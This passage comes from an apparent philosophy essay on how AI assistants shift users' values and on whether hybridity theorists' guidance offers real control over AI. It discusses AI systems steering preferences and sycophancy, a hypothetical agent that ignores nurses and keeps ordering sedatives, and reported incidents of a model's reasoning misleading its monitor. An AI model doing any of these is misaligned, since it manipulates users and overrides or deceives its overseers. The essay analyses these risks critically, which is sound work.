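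Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger study in March 2026. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, 2,582 people in two experiments wrote about important social issues while an assistant offered biased completions, and their attitudes in a survey afterward moved toward the AI's position. An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, adds that most participants were unaware of what was happening. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift, and that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. Its explanation is that users end up writing the biased view themselves. A sentence they have accepted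 and finished looks like their own, so it is harder to disagree with than an argument they only read.

These results show that the AI influenced people, as a biased textbook might have, but not that it was part of anyone's mind. Finding no influence would not have refuted Clark, because Otto's notebook could be part of his mind without changing any of his opinions. But influence alone is enough to make people's values less independent of an AI system.

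How deep the influence goes is less certain. An opinion about social media, measured right after a writing task, is easier to change than a person's sense of what is fair. There is some evidence that the effects can last. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome that change, so the biased writing assistant can't be wrong simply because it changed people's minds.

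### Reward functions that an AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assistance game's assumption that θ, which stands for what the person wants, never changes. Two of them, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, had also worked on that game. In the new model, the AI's situation has this form:

M = ⟨ S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ} ⟩, with T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

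S is again the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of the AI's possible actions. Θ is now the set of the person's possible states of mind, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she evaluates things. The important change is in T, which gives the probability of both the next state of the world and the next θ after each action. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good according to one reward function and bad according to another.

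Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of acting is best by every set of preferences (θ) that the person could come to have. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one is worth −100 to him. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further one is then worth +100 to him. Suppose a system scores each of Bob's reactions by his preferences at the time and tries to maximize the total. Showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so the system will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even though nobody instructed it to.

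Using only Bob's initial preferences avoids this, provided he starts out as the ordinary Bob. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking for his preferences again every few months may not help, since the converted Bob will ask to stay as he is.

An assistant that serves someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him until he becomes a poet, and he will then dislike his life.

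Carroll and colleagues point out that someone has to choose which preferences to judge outcomes by, even if we treat changeable tastes as part of the world, as a defender of the assistance game might. They compare eight rules for choosing and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is so cautious that following it often means doing nothing. Their tiny, invented cases prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would.

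### A year of evenings

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to organise her free evenings for a year. It can keep booking rehearsals with her choir, which would leave her preferences as they are. Or it can offer her audio dramas that it generates to suit her, and she would gradually come to prefer these to singing with other people. The invented scores below show how good each year would be according to different preferences.

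| Preferences that do the judging | Choir | Dramas | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: those she has now | 60 | 40 | Choir |
| Final: those a year of dramas would give her | 30 | 90 | Dramas |
| Reflective: those she would have after considering both lives with full information | 65 | 45 | Choir |

An assistant designed to maximize her satisfaction at the end of the year will choose the dramas. It compares 90 for the dramas with 60 for the choir, because after a year of choir she would still have her present preferences. This comparison assumes that a point represents the same amount of satisfaction for both versions of her. If the later woman's points were worth half as much, her scores would be 45 for the dramas and 15 for the choir. She would still prefer the dramas, but the assistant would compare 45 with 60 and choose the choir.

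The reflective scores are based on the assumption that, on reflection, she would care a good deal about her friends in the choir. If the dramas were replaced with volunteering at a hospice, which she expects to find grim but would come to love, the initial and final scores could be the same, yet many people would expect her reflective preferences to favour the hospice, perhaps by 80 to 50. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose numbers also fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. The initial and final scores therefore can't settle whether the assistant should change her, and the reflective scores can do so only because somebody has already decided what counts as good reflection.

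The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves, which could serve as a compromise. If her present preferences get a weight of *p* and her later ones get the rest, the choir scores 30 + 30*p* and the dramas score 90 − 50*p*, so the choir wins if *p* is above 0.75. This makes the disagreement more precise, but it doesn't determine what *p* should be. It also seems odd to give weight to a future self who will exist only if the assistant creates her.

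Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, under which the AI may do only what every reachable version of the person considers at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Suppose that without the assistant she would carry on with the choir. The rule then forbids the dramas, because her present self scores them 20 points lower than the choir. It would allow a plan that kept the choir and added one drama a week if that plan scored, say, 62 by her present preferences and 50 by her later ones, compared with 60 and 30 for the choir alone. If the plan scored 59 by her present preferences, the rule would forbid it, however much she would enjoy it later.

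In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that doing nothing always passes this test, so a system that follows the rule may often do nothing. The rule also rejects any plan that conflicts with what the person wants now. That seems right for a woman who likes her choir, but if she were spending her evenings drinking alone, the rule could block any plan that would help her quit.

### Telling acceptable change from manipulation

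People's answers about what they prefer can change even when their values haven't. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic finding that people like a medical treatment better when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures are equivalent. An assistant that asked about the treatment in both ways might record a change in values that never happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) therefore distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from changes it might ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing why people's answers changed. The paper also recommends different technical remedies for the two cases, such as weighting people's answers differently when their views have changed and using methods that tolerate random error when they haven't.

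Kanwal and Tran don't try to stop AI systems from influencing people, which they consider impossible. They propose limits on how it happens, including a limit on the amount:

Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

Δₜ is the distance at time t between the preferences a person is expected to have with the AI and those she would have had under some baseline. B is the total allowance, and δ is the largest distance allowed at any one time. Because the sum includes the distance at every step, early influence uses more of the allowance. If an assistant shifts the woman's preferences by 5 points in January and they stay there, the shift uses 60 points over twelve monthly steps, while the same shift in December uses 5.

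Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education, the baseline could be what a human tutor would have done, rather than life without any help. But a limit on the amount of change treats the hospice and the dramas alike, so people also need ways to judge the kind of change. Another of their limits helps with this: an AI shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate. They found in earlier research that students' preferences about education changed when someone corrected their mistaken beliefs about learning. Few people would call that manipulation, but many disagreements about values involve no factual error.

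The most natural test is **endorsement on reflection**, or whether the person approves of the change after thinking it over. In Kanwal and Tran's version, she judges it by the preferences she has at the end. The dramas pass that test, because a woman who has spent a year enjoying them is glad she did. Kanwal and Tran don't rely on this version alone, partly because it fails where manipulation has worked best. We could make the test stricter by also asking her beforehand, and by asking about the method as well as the result. She might be happy for a friend to talk her out of the choir, but not for an assistant to get her to leave it by failing to remind her of rehearsals.

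This test is less reliable if AI also helps with the reflection. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, on sycophantic AI, which tells users what they want to hear. Sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, but they trusted it more. If someone asks such an assistant whether she was right to leave the choir, it will probably tell her she was.

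She can still use the test if she doesn't reflect with that assistant alone. She could talk to an old friend from the choir, or ask another company's assistant to make the best case for going back. If she approves of the change in all these conversations, we can be more confident in her approval than if she approves in only one. But her approval doesn't settle the matter, because events expose mistaken values less often than they expose factual errors, such as when supervisors who share an AI's errors eventually face a bridge that doesn't fit.

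**Openness** depends on whether she would still have changed if she had known what the assistant was doing and why. The slot machines with misleading reels fail this test because they depend on players not knowing the odds. The test's main advantage is that other people can partly apply it for her. An inspector can find out whether a company told its users that it earns more when they listen to dramas, even if every user has come to love the dramas.

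Disclosure isn't always enough, however, as the failed warnings in the 2026 experiments suggest. Knowing that an assistant is biased helps only if you can tell which of your thoughts came from it. Gutoreva and colleagues call this ability *source monitoring*, remembering and evaluating where information came from. It allows people to discount what they heard from unreliable sources. A writing assistant makes this harder because its suggestions end up inside the user's own paragraphs. A log of accepted suggestions would help, as long as the user didn't rely on the same assistant to interpret it.

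Openness is also too strict as a general requirement. Parents teach two-year-olds to share long before the children can understand why, and hardly anyone calls this manipulation. The requirement works better for companies that influence adults.

**Reversibility** depends least on anyone's reflection. If she can get her old preferences back, she has lost less to the assistant. Researchers can sometimes test this by removing the technology. In a study Kanwal and Tran cite, randomly chosen people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections. They became less politically polarised, followed the news less and reported greater well-being. The Japanese government could take its application away from some officials for three months and see whether their ideas about a fair subsidy moved back. This would work even if all the officials had done their thinking with AI, but less well if their colleagues,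 their newspapers and the families who wrote to them kept using similar systems.

But a person who can go back may never want to. The converted Bob could stop reading about conspiracies tomorrow, but he won't. The old option may also disappear. If the other singers stay at home with their own dramas and the choir closes, the woman can't rejoin it even if her old preferences return. And some changes that people are right to value are permanent, such as learning to read or becoming a parent. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform people in ways they can't fully foresee, and Tomašev and colleagues add that an AI that anchors people to their current values might prevent such experiences.

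The tests can therefore give different results. Volunteering at the hospice might change the woman permanently, with her full knowledge and lasting approval. A biased autocomplete might shift one of her opinions for only a week, but without her noticing. I would worry more about the autocomplete, which suggests that being able to reverse a change matters most when the person had no chance to judge it beforehand.

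### Keeping values or keeping the ability to revise them

People who want AI to preserve human values may mean that humans should go on caring about what they care about now, or that humans should remain able to change their values for good reasons. An AI system can do one without the other. If an assistant hides every objection to its user's values, they stay the same, but she loses much of her ability to revise them. If it shows her a good argument and she gives up a value she has held for thirty years, she still has that ability.

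Tomašev and colleagues model what happens when assistants hold people to their past values. In its simplest form, with one person and one assistant, the model has two equations:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

V is the person's values, M is the assistant's record of them, and E is the values that would suit her present circumstances. Learning from experience moves V toward E at rate w, the assistant pulls V toward M with strength α, and M moves toward V at rate λ. If circumstances change at a steady speed, her values end up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind her circumstances.

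In the simulations, w is normally 0.05 and λ is 0.1. Without any pull from the assistant, her values would be 20 steps out of date. With the standard pull of 0.1 they are 40 steps out of date, and with a pull of 0.5 they are 120. Updating the record faster, by raising λ to 0.5, cuts the delay at the standard pull from 40 steps to 24. In this model, the danger comes from an assistant that has a lot of influence and an outdated record of its user.

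Tomašev and colleagues also describe a *trust trap*. In their model, people use an assistant as long as its picture of their values matches the values they hold. If a person and her assistant both fail to keep up with changing circumstances in the same way, the match stays close and she sees no reason to stop using it. For example, the official and her application could agree perfectly about subsidies while rents doubled.

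These results come from equations and simulations, not from observing people, and the model assumes that assistants pull people toward their past. It also assumes that some set of values suits the circumstances best, but real disagreements lack such an independent standard. Tomašev and colleagues do not equate fitting in with being right, and they note that resisting social change can be a moral duty. For example, it would be good to have values 120 steps out of date in a country that was turning fascist.

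The argument against preserving only the content of our values doesn't depend on the model. An assistant that had preserved the values of a plantation owner in 1780 would have helped to preserve slavery. Our present values probably include some mistakes too, and we can't tell an AI to leave them out because we don't know which they are.

Preserving the ability to revise values isn't neutral either. A nun who has taken her final vows may not want an AI assistant that keeps asking whether she wants to reconsider them, and she can remain able to reconsider without those prompts. People also need some values in order to revise others. Someone who cared nothing for evidence or for other people's complaints would have no reason to change her mind about anything. Preserving the ability to revise values therefore requires preserving at least some of the values themselves.

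Kanwal and Tran include something close to this ability in their proposal, which they call *empowerment*. The less certain an AI system is about what someone really wants, the more it should protect her future options, including her capacity to think differently later. An assistant that applied this principle too strongly would be tiresome, because it would never let anyone settle on anything. They also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a spell checker would need little of this, and an assistant that talks to someone every day for years would need much more.

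To be able to revise her idea of a fair subsidy, the official needs to hear from families who think the subsidy is too low and to know that other cities do it differently. She also needs enough practice to write an answer of her own and enough authority to send it. Several of these conditions involve technology, from the archive to the telephone, and none requires her to have formed her values without it. But she does need to hear objections to what her application writes from sources other than the application. If it also summarised the families' letters and softened them slightly, she could read the summaries with an open mind and still find no reason to revise her idea of a fair subsidy.

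## What do hybridity theorists offer in place of control?

Somebody has to make sure that the official in Tokyo hears objections her application hasn't filtered. Verbeek and others who think humans and technology belong together have made practical proposals for such arrangements, which they usually call guidance or co-regulation rather than control. These proposals could replace control only if they also worked when a machine does something that nobody wants.

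### Freedom among influences

Verbeek takes his idea of freedom from the late work of Foucault, the French philosopher and historian. In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault had argued that institutions such as prisons, schools and factories produce the kind of people they need. His best-known example is the Panopticon, a design for a circular prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching, so they learn to watch themselves. If power forms people this thoroughly, it is hard to see who could resist it.

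Foucault later studied Greek and Roman texts about how to live. Their readers kept diaries, analysed their dreams, dieted and consulted mentors. They were trying to gain some mastery over their own lives, which didn't require escaping every influence. Foucault concluded that people practise freedom by dealing actively with whatever influences them. A gambler who walks home by a street without a casino is free in this sense, although casinos still affect his route.

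Verbeek's *Resistance is futile* (2013) applies this to technology. Verbeek argues there that people become who they are within power relations, so those relations are not an outside threat. In a passage from *Moralizing Technology* that Rao and colleagues quote, he compares people's dependence on technology to their dependence on "language, oxygen, or gravity". A woman who notices that her phone makes her impatient can't step outside all technology to decide what to do about it, but she can leave the phone in the hall during dinner.

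The comparison with gravity is limited because a company can design an AI assistant, sell it and change it overnight. It therefore makes sense to ask who decided how the assistant works and who profits from it.

Foucault thought that no society could exist without power relations, but he distinguished them from domination, which leaves people no room for manoeuvre. Verbeek makes a similar exception for "complete domination", where technology works by force and compulsion. His account of freedom therefore applies only while people still have some room to respond, and it can't replace whatever preserves that room.

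### Feenberg's worry about power

In *Resistance is futile*, Verbeek criticizes Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who draws on Marx and on the Frankfurt School, a group of German critics of capitalist society. Verbeek thinks Feenberg depends too much on a contrast between oppression and liberation. Feenberg also borrowed the French thinker Michel de Certeau's idea of tactics, the small ways people bend systems that others run. Verbeek wants to replace such resistance with "critical and creative accompaniment" of new technologies.

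In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg explains why accompaniment may not be enough. Managers in most companies have what he calls *operational autonomy*, meaning they can make technical decisions without answering to the people affected. They use it to choose machines that make workers easier to supervise, and these machines then strengthen the managers' position. Competition pushes managers to do this even if they aren't greedy.

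Feenberg contrasts this control from above with control from below, in which subordinates choose the person who coordinates them. He also describes collegial control, in which skilled staff keep much of their independence and have a formal right to advise. Many schools worked this way until test scores and rankings allowed administrators to manage teachers from above.

Suppose the Japanese application recorded how many drafts each official approved in an hour. Our official could think critically about this number and even refuse to look at it, but her manager would still consider it when deciding on promotions. To change that, she would need a say in what the application records. Feenberg thinks ethical designers can't solve the problem alone, since they usually work to criteria their employers set.

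Feenberg's example of ordinary people correcting experts is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. Residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, and a scientist helped them by testing it and found lead. Feenberg thinks such protests may have to look hostile before experts will start a conversation. He admits that the public can be badly wrong, as in the movement against vaccination. But he thinks people remember such cases better than the many useful corrections that engineers have made standard practice.

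The two philosophers are closer in their views than the title *Resistance is futile* suggests. Feenberg (2013), in *The Mediation is the Message*, wants to criticise modern technology without "romantic and anti-modern afterthoughts", so he isn't defending an original humanity that machines have spoiled. He hopes that conflicts will end in better designs, such as the electric car, which serves both commuters and environmentalists. Rao and colleagues report that he conceded his earlier language of dominators and oppressed was misleading, and they find both men too willing to work within capitalism.

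Feenberg still has the stronger argument about resistance. Even if nobody is outside all power relations, people can oppose a particular one from within. Rent strikes sometimes succeed, for example, even though the strikers are tenants only because of their relation to a landlord.

### Caring for a hybrid self

The Dutch philosopher Steven Dorrestijn also starts from Foucault. His *The Uses of Reason in Times of Technical Mediation* (2015) adapts the ancient art of living into a critical ethics of technology. He sees people as hybrids who can't undo their connections with technology but can take care of themselves by working on the quality of those connections.

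Dorrestijn accuses Verbeek of treating the way technology steers people as an answer for ethics, when it is the problem ethics should examine. The criticism goes back to Latour's example of hotels that attached heavy weights to their room keys, so guests left the keys at the desk to be rid of them. Latour said the hotels had delegated a moral task to an object. Dorrestijn objects that ethics should ask whether a hotel ought to steer its guests this way and whether things could be different. If the steering itself counts as ethics, being ethical comes close to obeying our devices, which Dorrestijn doesn't think Verbeek intends.

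This is a fair objection to the claim that things share in morality, but less fair to Verbeek's practical work, in which he asks people to discuss exactly how technologies steer them.

Dorrestijn's own approach is to study how people get used to a technology and adapt it to their purposes. The official could write the first sentence of each answer herself before opening the draft, or keep a diary of the answers she regrets approving. After a few years, she might see from the diary that her idea of a frank answer had changed. But she would have to do this work alone, in what little free time she has in the evenings, while the supplier could change the application for every official at once.

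### Guidance ethics on a psychiatric ward

*Guidance ethics* is Verbeek's proposal for doing such work together. *Postphenomenology and Ethics* explains that it grew out of his studies of how devices shape experience. He turned it into a method with Daniël Tijink of ECP, a Dutch platform that brings together companies, government and civil society. ECP's *Guidance ethics approach* describes the guidance as mutual, since people guide both technology in its social roles and society in dealing with technology.

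Guidance ethics is supposed to work from inside a technology's development and from the bottom up, with the people the technology affects. Verbeek, in *Guidance Ethics as Enabling Infrastructure*, contrasts this with assessment "from outside", such as an ethics committee that approves or rejects a finished product.

*Aanpak begeleidingsethiek* (Verbeek and Tijink, 2019) illustrates the three-phase method with an AI system from the university hospital in Utrecht that predicts aggression by psychiatric patients. The hospital had tested the system but not yet put it into use.

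Participants first describe the case, meaning the technology in its actual setting, in language an interested outsider can follow. The Utrecht system turns anonymised texts, such as intake and incident reports, into numbers and estimates the chance of aggression within, for example, thirty days. Staff report hundreds of aggressive incidents a year. The system predicts them slightly better than special questionnaires and much better than the staff's own impressions. After a warning, staff and patient can choose a response together, such as medication, more exercise or a relative staying overnight.

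Patients, relatives, care workers and others then meet for the dialogue, usually in a workshop of 10 to 30 people. They list possible effects, without at first judging how likely or desirable these are, and look for the values behind people's reactions. For example, a patient who says he feels watched may be concerned about privacy or autonomy.

*Options for action.* Finally, they look for changes to the technology, to its surroundings and to people's behaviour:

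| Where the change happens | Options for the Utrecht system |
|---|---|
| Technology | Show the prediction only after the psychiatrist has entered her own analysis; make the reasons for a prediction easier to understand |
| Surroundings | Always combine a professional's judgment with the system's; give patients and others a "red button" to have a prediction ignored and the old way of working resumed |
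| Behaviour | Train staff to explain the system as they would an MRI scan; tell patients about it and about their right to a second opinion |

Suppose 10 of 100 patients will become aggressive if nobody intervenes, and the system flags 16 patients, including 8 of those 10. If staff give all 16 extra medication and none becomes aggressive, the records will show 16 apparent successes, although 8 of these patients would have stayed calm anyway. A psychiatrist who has first written down her own view may disagree with the system about some of those 8, and a patient can press the red button. Both give the ward a chance to discover false alarms that would not show up in the system's records.

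But the red button works only while clinicians can still do the work without AI. In the tumour study that Bengio and colleagues describe, clinicians' unaided performance fell after three months with AI. If something similar happened on the ward, a patient who pressed the button would get the judgment of clinicians who were out of practice. A psychiatrist's first analysis would also be less independent if she had spent years learning from the system's predictions.

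Verbeek and Tijink ask "how?" about a technology before "yes or no?" because they think an early verdict keeps people from noticing useful options. They add that if the technology turns out to be incompatible with people's values, the answer to "how?" can be "not". According to an online FutureLearn course, guidance ethics doesn't always lead to a favourable judgement of new technologies, although its main aim is to find the conditions under which people would want them.

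Facebook's news feed, another of their examples, shows what this order of questions can miss. They note that engagement, roughly how much users react to a post, is an important factor in the algorithm's ranking. Their sample options include removing fake accounts, working with fact-checkers and teaching media literacy. None would give users or the public a say in whether engagement should count so heavily. Facebook had supplied the case and belonged to the working group behind the method, along with Microsoft, IBM, several ministries, the police, care institutions and universities. The published member list includes no patients' organisation or trade union.

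This doesn't prove that the companies dictated the results, and Verbeek and Tijink want everyone affected to have a voice in each dialogue. They also recommend inviting people with the power to act, which makes the dialogue more likely to lead to action. But the organisation that runs the technology often decides whether to hold the dialogue and what to do with the results, so Feenberg would say that it keeps its operational autonomy.

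### Designing a pair that corrects itself

Gutoreva and colleagues propose co-regulation as an alternative to constraining AI from outside. It relies more on the design of the AI system. They want systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty, show where information came from and let users compare sources. When the stakes are high, the system should prompt users to check. They also want "co-attention", meaning that a user can see what the AI is focusing on.

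The application in Tokyo might give the official something specific to disagree with. It might show her which law a subsidy figure came from, warn her that a newer law may have replaced it, and show that a city government gives a different figure. If the answer was going to parliament, it might also prompt her to confirm the figure.

If the application asked for confirmation every time, she would soon start dismissing the requests. It therefore has to ask only when the stakes are high, and somebody has to decide when that is. If the application decides, it also decides when she should doubt it. An uncertainty signal has a similar weakness, because a system that is confidently wrong gives no warning.

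Gutoreva and colleagues point out that some closed loops between people and machines already work. In neurofeedback, a device measures a person's brain activity and shows it to her, and she learns to regulate her attention. "Just-in-time" health programs estimate someone's state of mind and offer support when she is likely to accept it. Gutoreva and colleagues say both have the structure of co-regulation.

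The casino system that timed its vouchers to keep a gambler playing has this structure too. Its feedback loop might look the same in a diagram as that of a program that helps people stop gambling. The two differ in whose goal the loop serves and whether the gambler agreed to it. Gutoreva and colleagues would reject the casino system because they want co-regulation to protect people's ability to evaluate what they believe. But that requirement comes from their values, not from the idea of mutual adjustment, so a designer can't tell from "co-regulation" alone which loops to build.

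### Hybrids that people can still correct

*Cognition spaces* compares combinations of humans and AI by the complexity of the AI, the depth of their exchange and the strength of human feedback control. A robot vacuum cleaner and its owner form an *instrumental* hybrid, in which the human makes the decisions and the machine can do only a few things. The human's attention limits how many such machines she can manage.

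In a *co-operative* hybrid, such as a person working with a language model, both partners have many possible ways of acting. If H is the set of ways of acting open to the human and A is the AI's set, they form a hybrid only where the two overlap:

H ∩ A ≠ ∅

Suppose the official is willing to send any frank answer, long or short, while the application will write only short answers, frank or evasive. They can work together on answers that are short and frank. If an update made all the application's drafts evasive, the two sets would no longer overlap and the co-operation would end, though the application could still produce drafts. The formula can describe this breakdown between partners only because it gives each of them a separate set.

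*Integrated* hybrids are more tightly coupled, so a person's corrections take effect quickly, but errors also spread faster when she stops correcting. *Cognition spaces* says this can happen to intelligent people, for example through isolation or attachment to a chatbot that constantly encourages them. The paper calls the result a "humanbot".

Someone worried about a friend's use of a chatbot could apply this distinction without persuading her to give up the chatbot. They could ask when she last disagreed with it and what happened next. But the paper's dimensions have no units, so we can't use them to determine how much feedback control is enough or when a close relationship has become dangerous.

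### Guiding, stopping and telling apart

The four proposals give different answers about who does the guiding and what that party can do.

| Proposal | Who guides? | Can they stop or reverse the technology? | Does it need distinct human and AI roles? | Can it handle a system that acts against its users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care of the self | The individual user | She can stop using it if she has an alternative | Yes, to examine what it does to her | Hardly |
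| Guidance ethics | Workshop participants, then whoever runs the system | Only if whoever runs it agrees | Yes, for a second, human judgment | Only if participants plan for it |
| Co-regulation | User and AI, within limits set by designers | The design proposals don't include a stop | Yes, since humans set the goals | Poorly, if the system supplies its own warnings |
| Regulated hybrids | The human partner | She can constrain it, by definition | Yes, to say whose feedback is strong | It describes the failure but offers no remedy |

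All four require distinguishing what the human does from what the AI does, but the AI can still be part of the human's mind. The Utrecht psychiatrist, for example, has to enter her analysis before she sees the prediction. This is equally useful whether the software is a tool or, as Clark might say of a more personal system, part of her thinking.

The proposals do worst with a system that acts against its users. The Utrecht system can harm patients only through people, because it produces an estimate and staff decide what to do with it. Suppose the hospital replaced it with an agent that could order medication, and the agent kept ordering sedatives for patients whom the nurses had reported as wrongly flagged. A nurse would then need a way to cut off the agent's access to the pharmacy. The red button wouldn't be enough, because it lets people ignore a judgment but doesn't stop a machine that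 acts on its own.

Co-regulation would be especially vulnerable if the agent gave a misleading account of its reasons, because a display that shows users what an AI is focusing on helps only if the display is accurate. Something similar happened in the incidents that Anthropic investigated, where a model's written reasoning misled the monitor that was supposed to catch it.

Verbeek and Tijink could reply that guidance should start long before such an emergency. Participants in a good workshop would ask what happens if the agent ignores a nurse, and would recommend a switch the agent can't reach. This is a strong reply, since people who work on a ward may think of dangers that engineers miss. But the participants would then be recommending control in the narrow sense, the ability to direct, correct and stop the system. Guidance can help people decide what kind of control they need, but they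 would still have to build it.

### Rejecting mastery, keeping influence

The hybridity theorists' best answer is that they never meant to give up influence over technology. In *Waardengedreven Dialogen Digitalisering*, Tijink (2023) describes the classical picture as one in which humans and technology are opponents, and humans have to master technology or defeat it. The theorists can reject this picture and still want a nurse to be able to stop an AI agent.

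The answer works against critics who take words like "accompaniment" to mean surrender. The theorists can also say that people who think only about commands and switches pay too little attention to how anyone comes to want to use them. The official could have a perfect off switch and never use it, because years of drafts had left her with no objections. A dialogue with families who receive the subsidy might give her reasons to object.

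The answer is less convincing on stopping a technology. Verbeek and Tijink say ethics can rarely halt the development of humans and technology. This is plausible for technology in general, but whether a hospital can stop using a particular system depends largely on how it has prepared. It needs a contract it can end and records it can read without the supplier's software. It also needs nurses who can still judge a patient's mood for themselves, and it has to keep training them even in years when nobody stops the system.

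Verbeek and Tijink compare humans and technology to dance partners who continually respond to each other. The comparison suits their view well because neither partner commands the other and both affect where they go, though dancers can also let go of each other.
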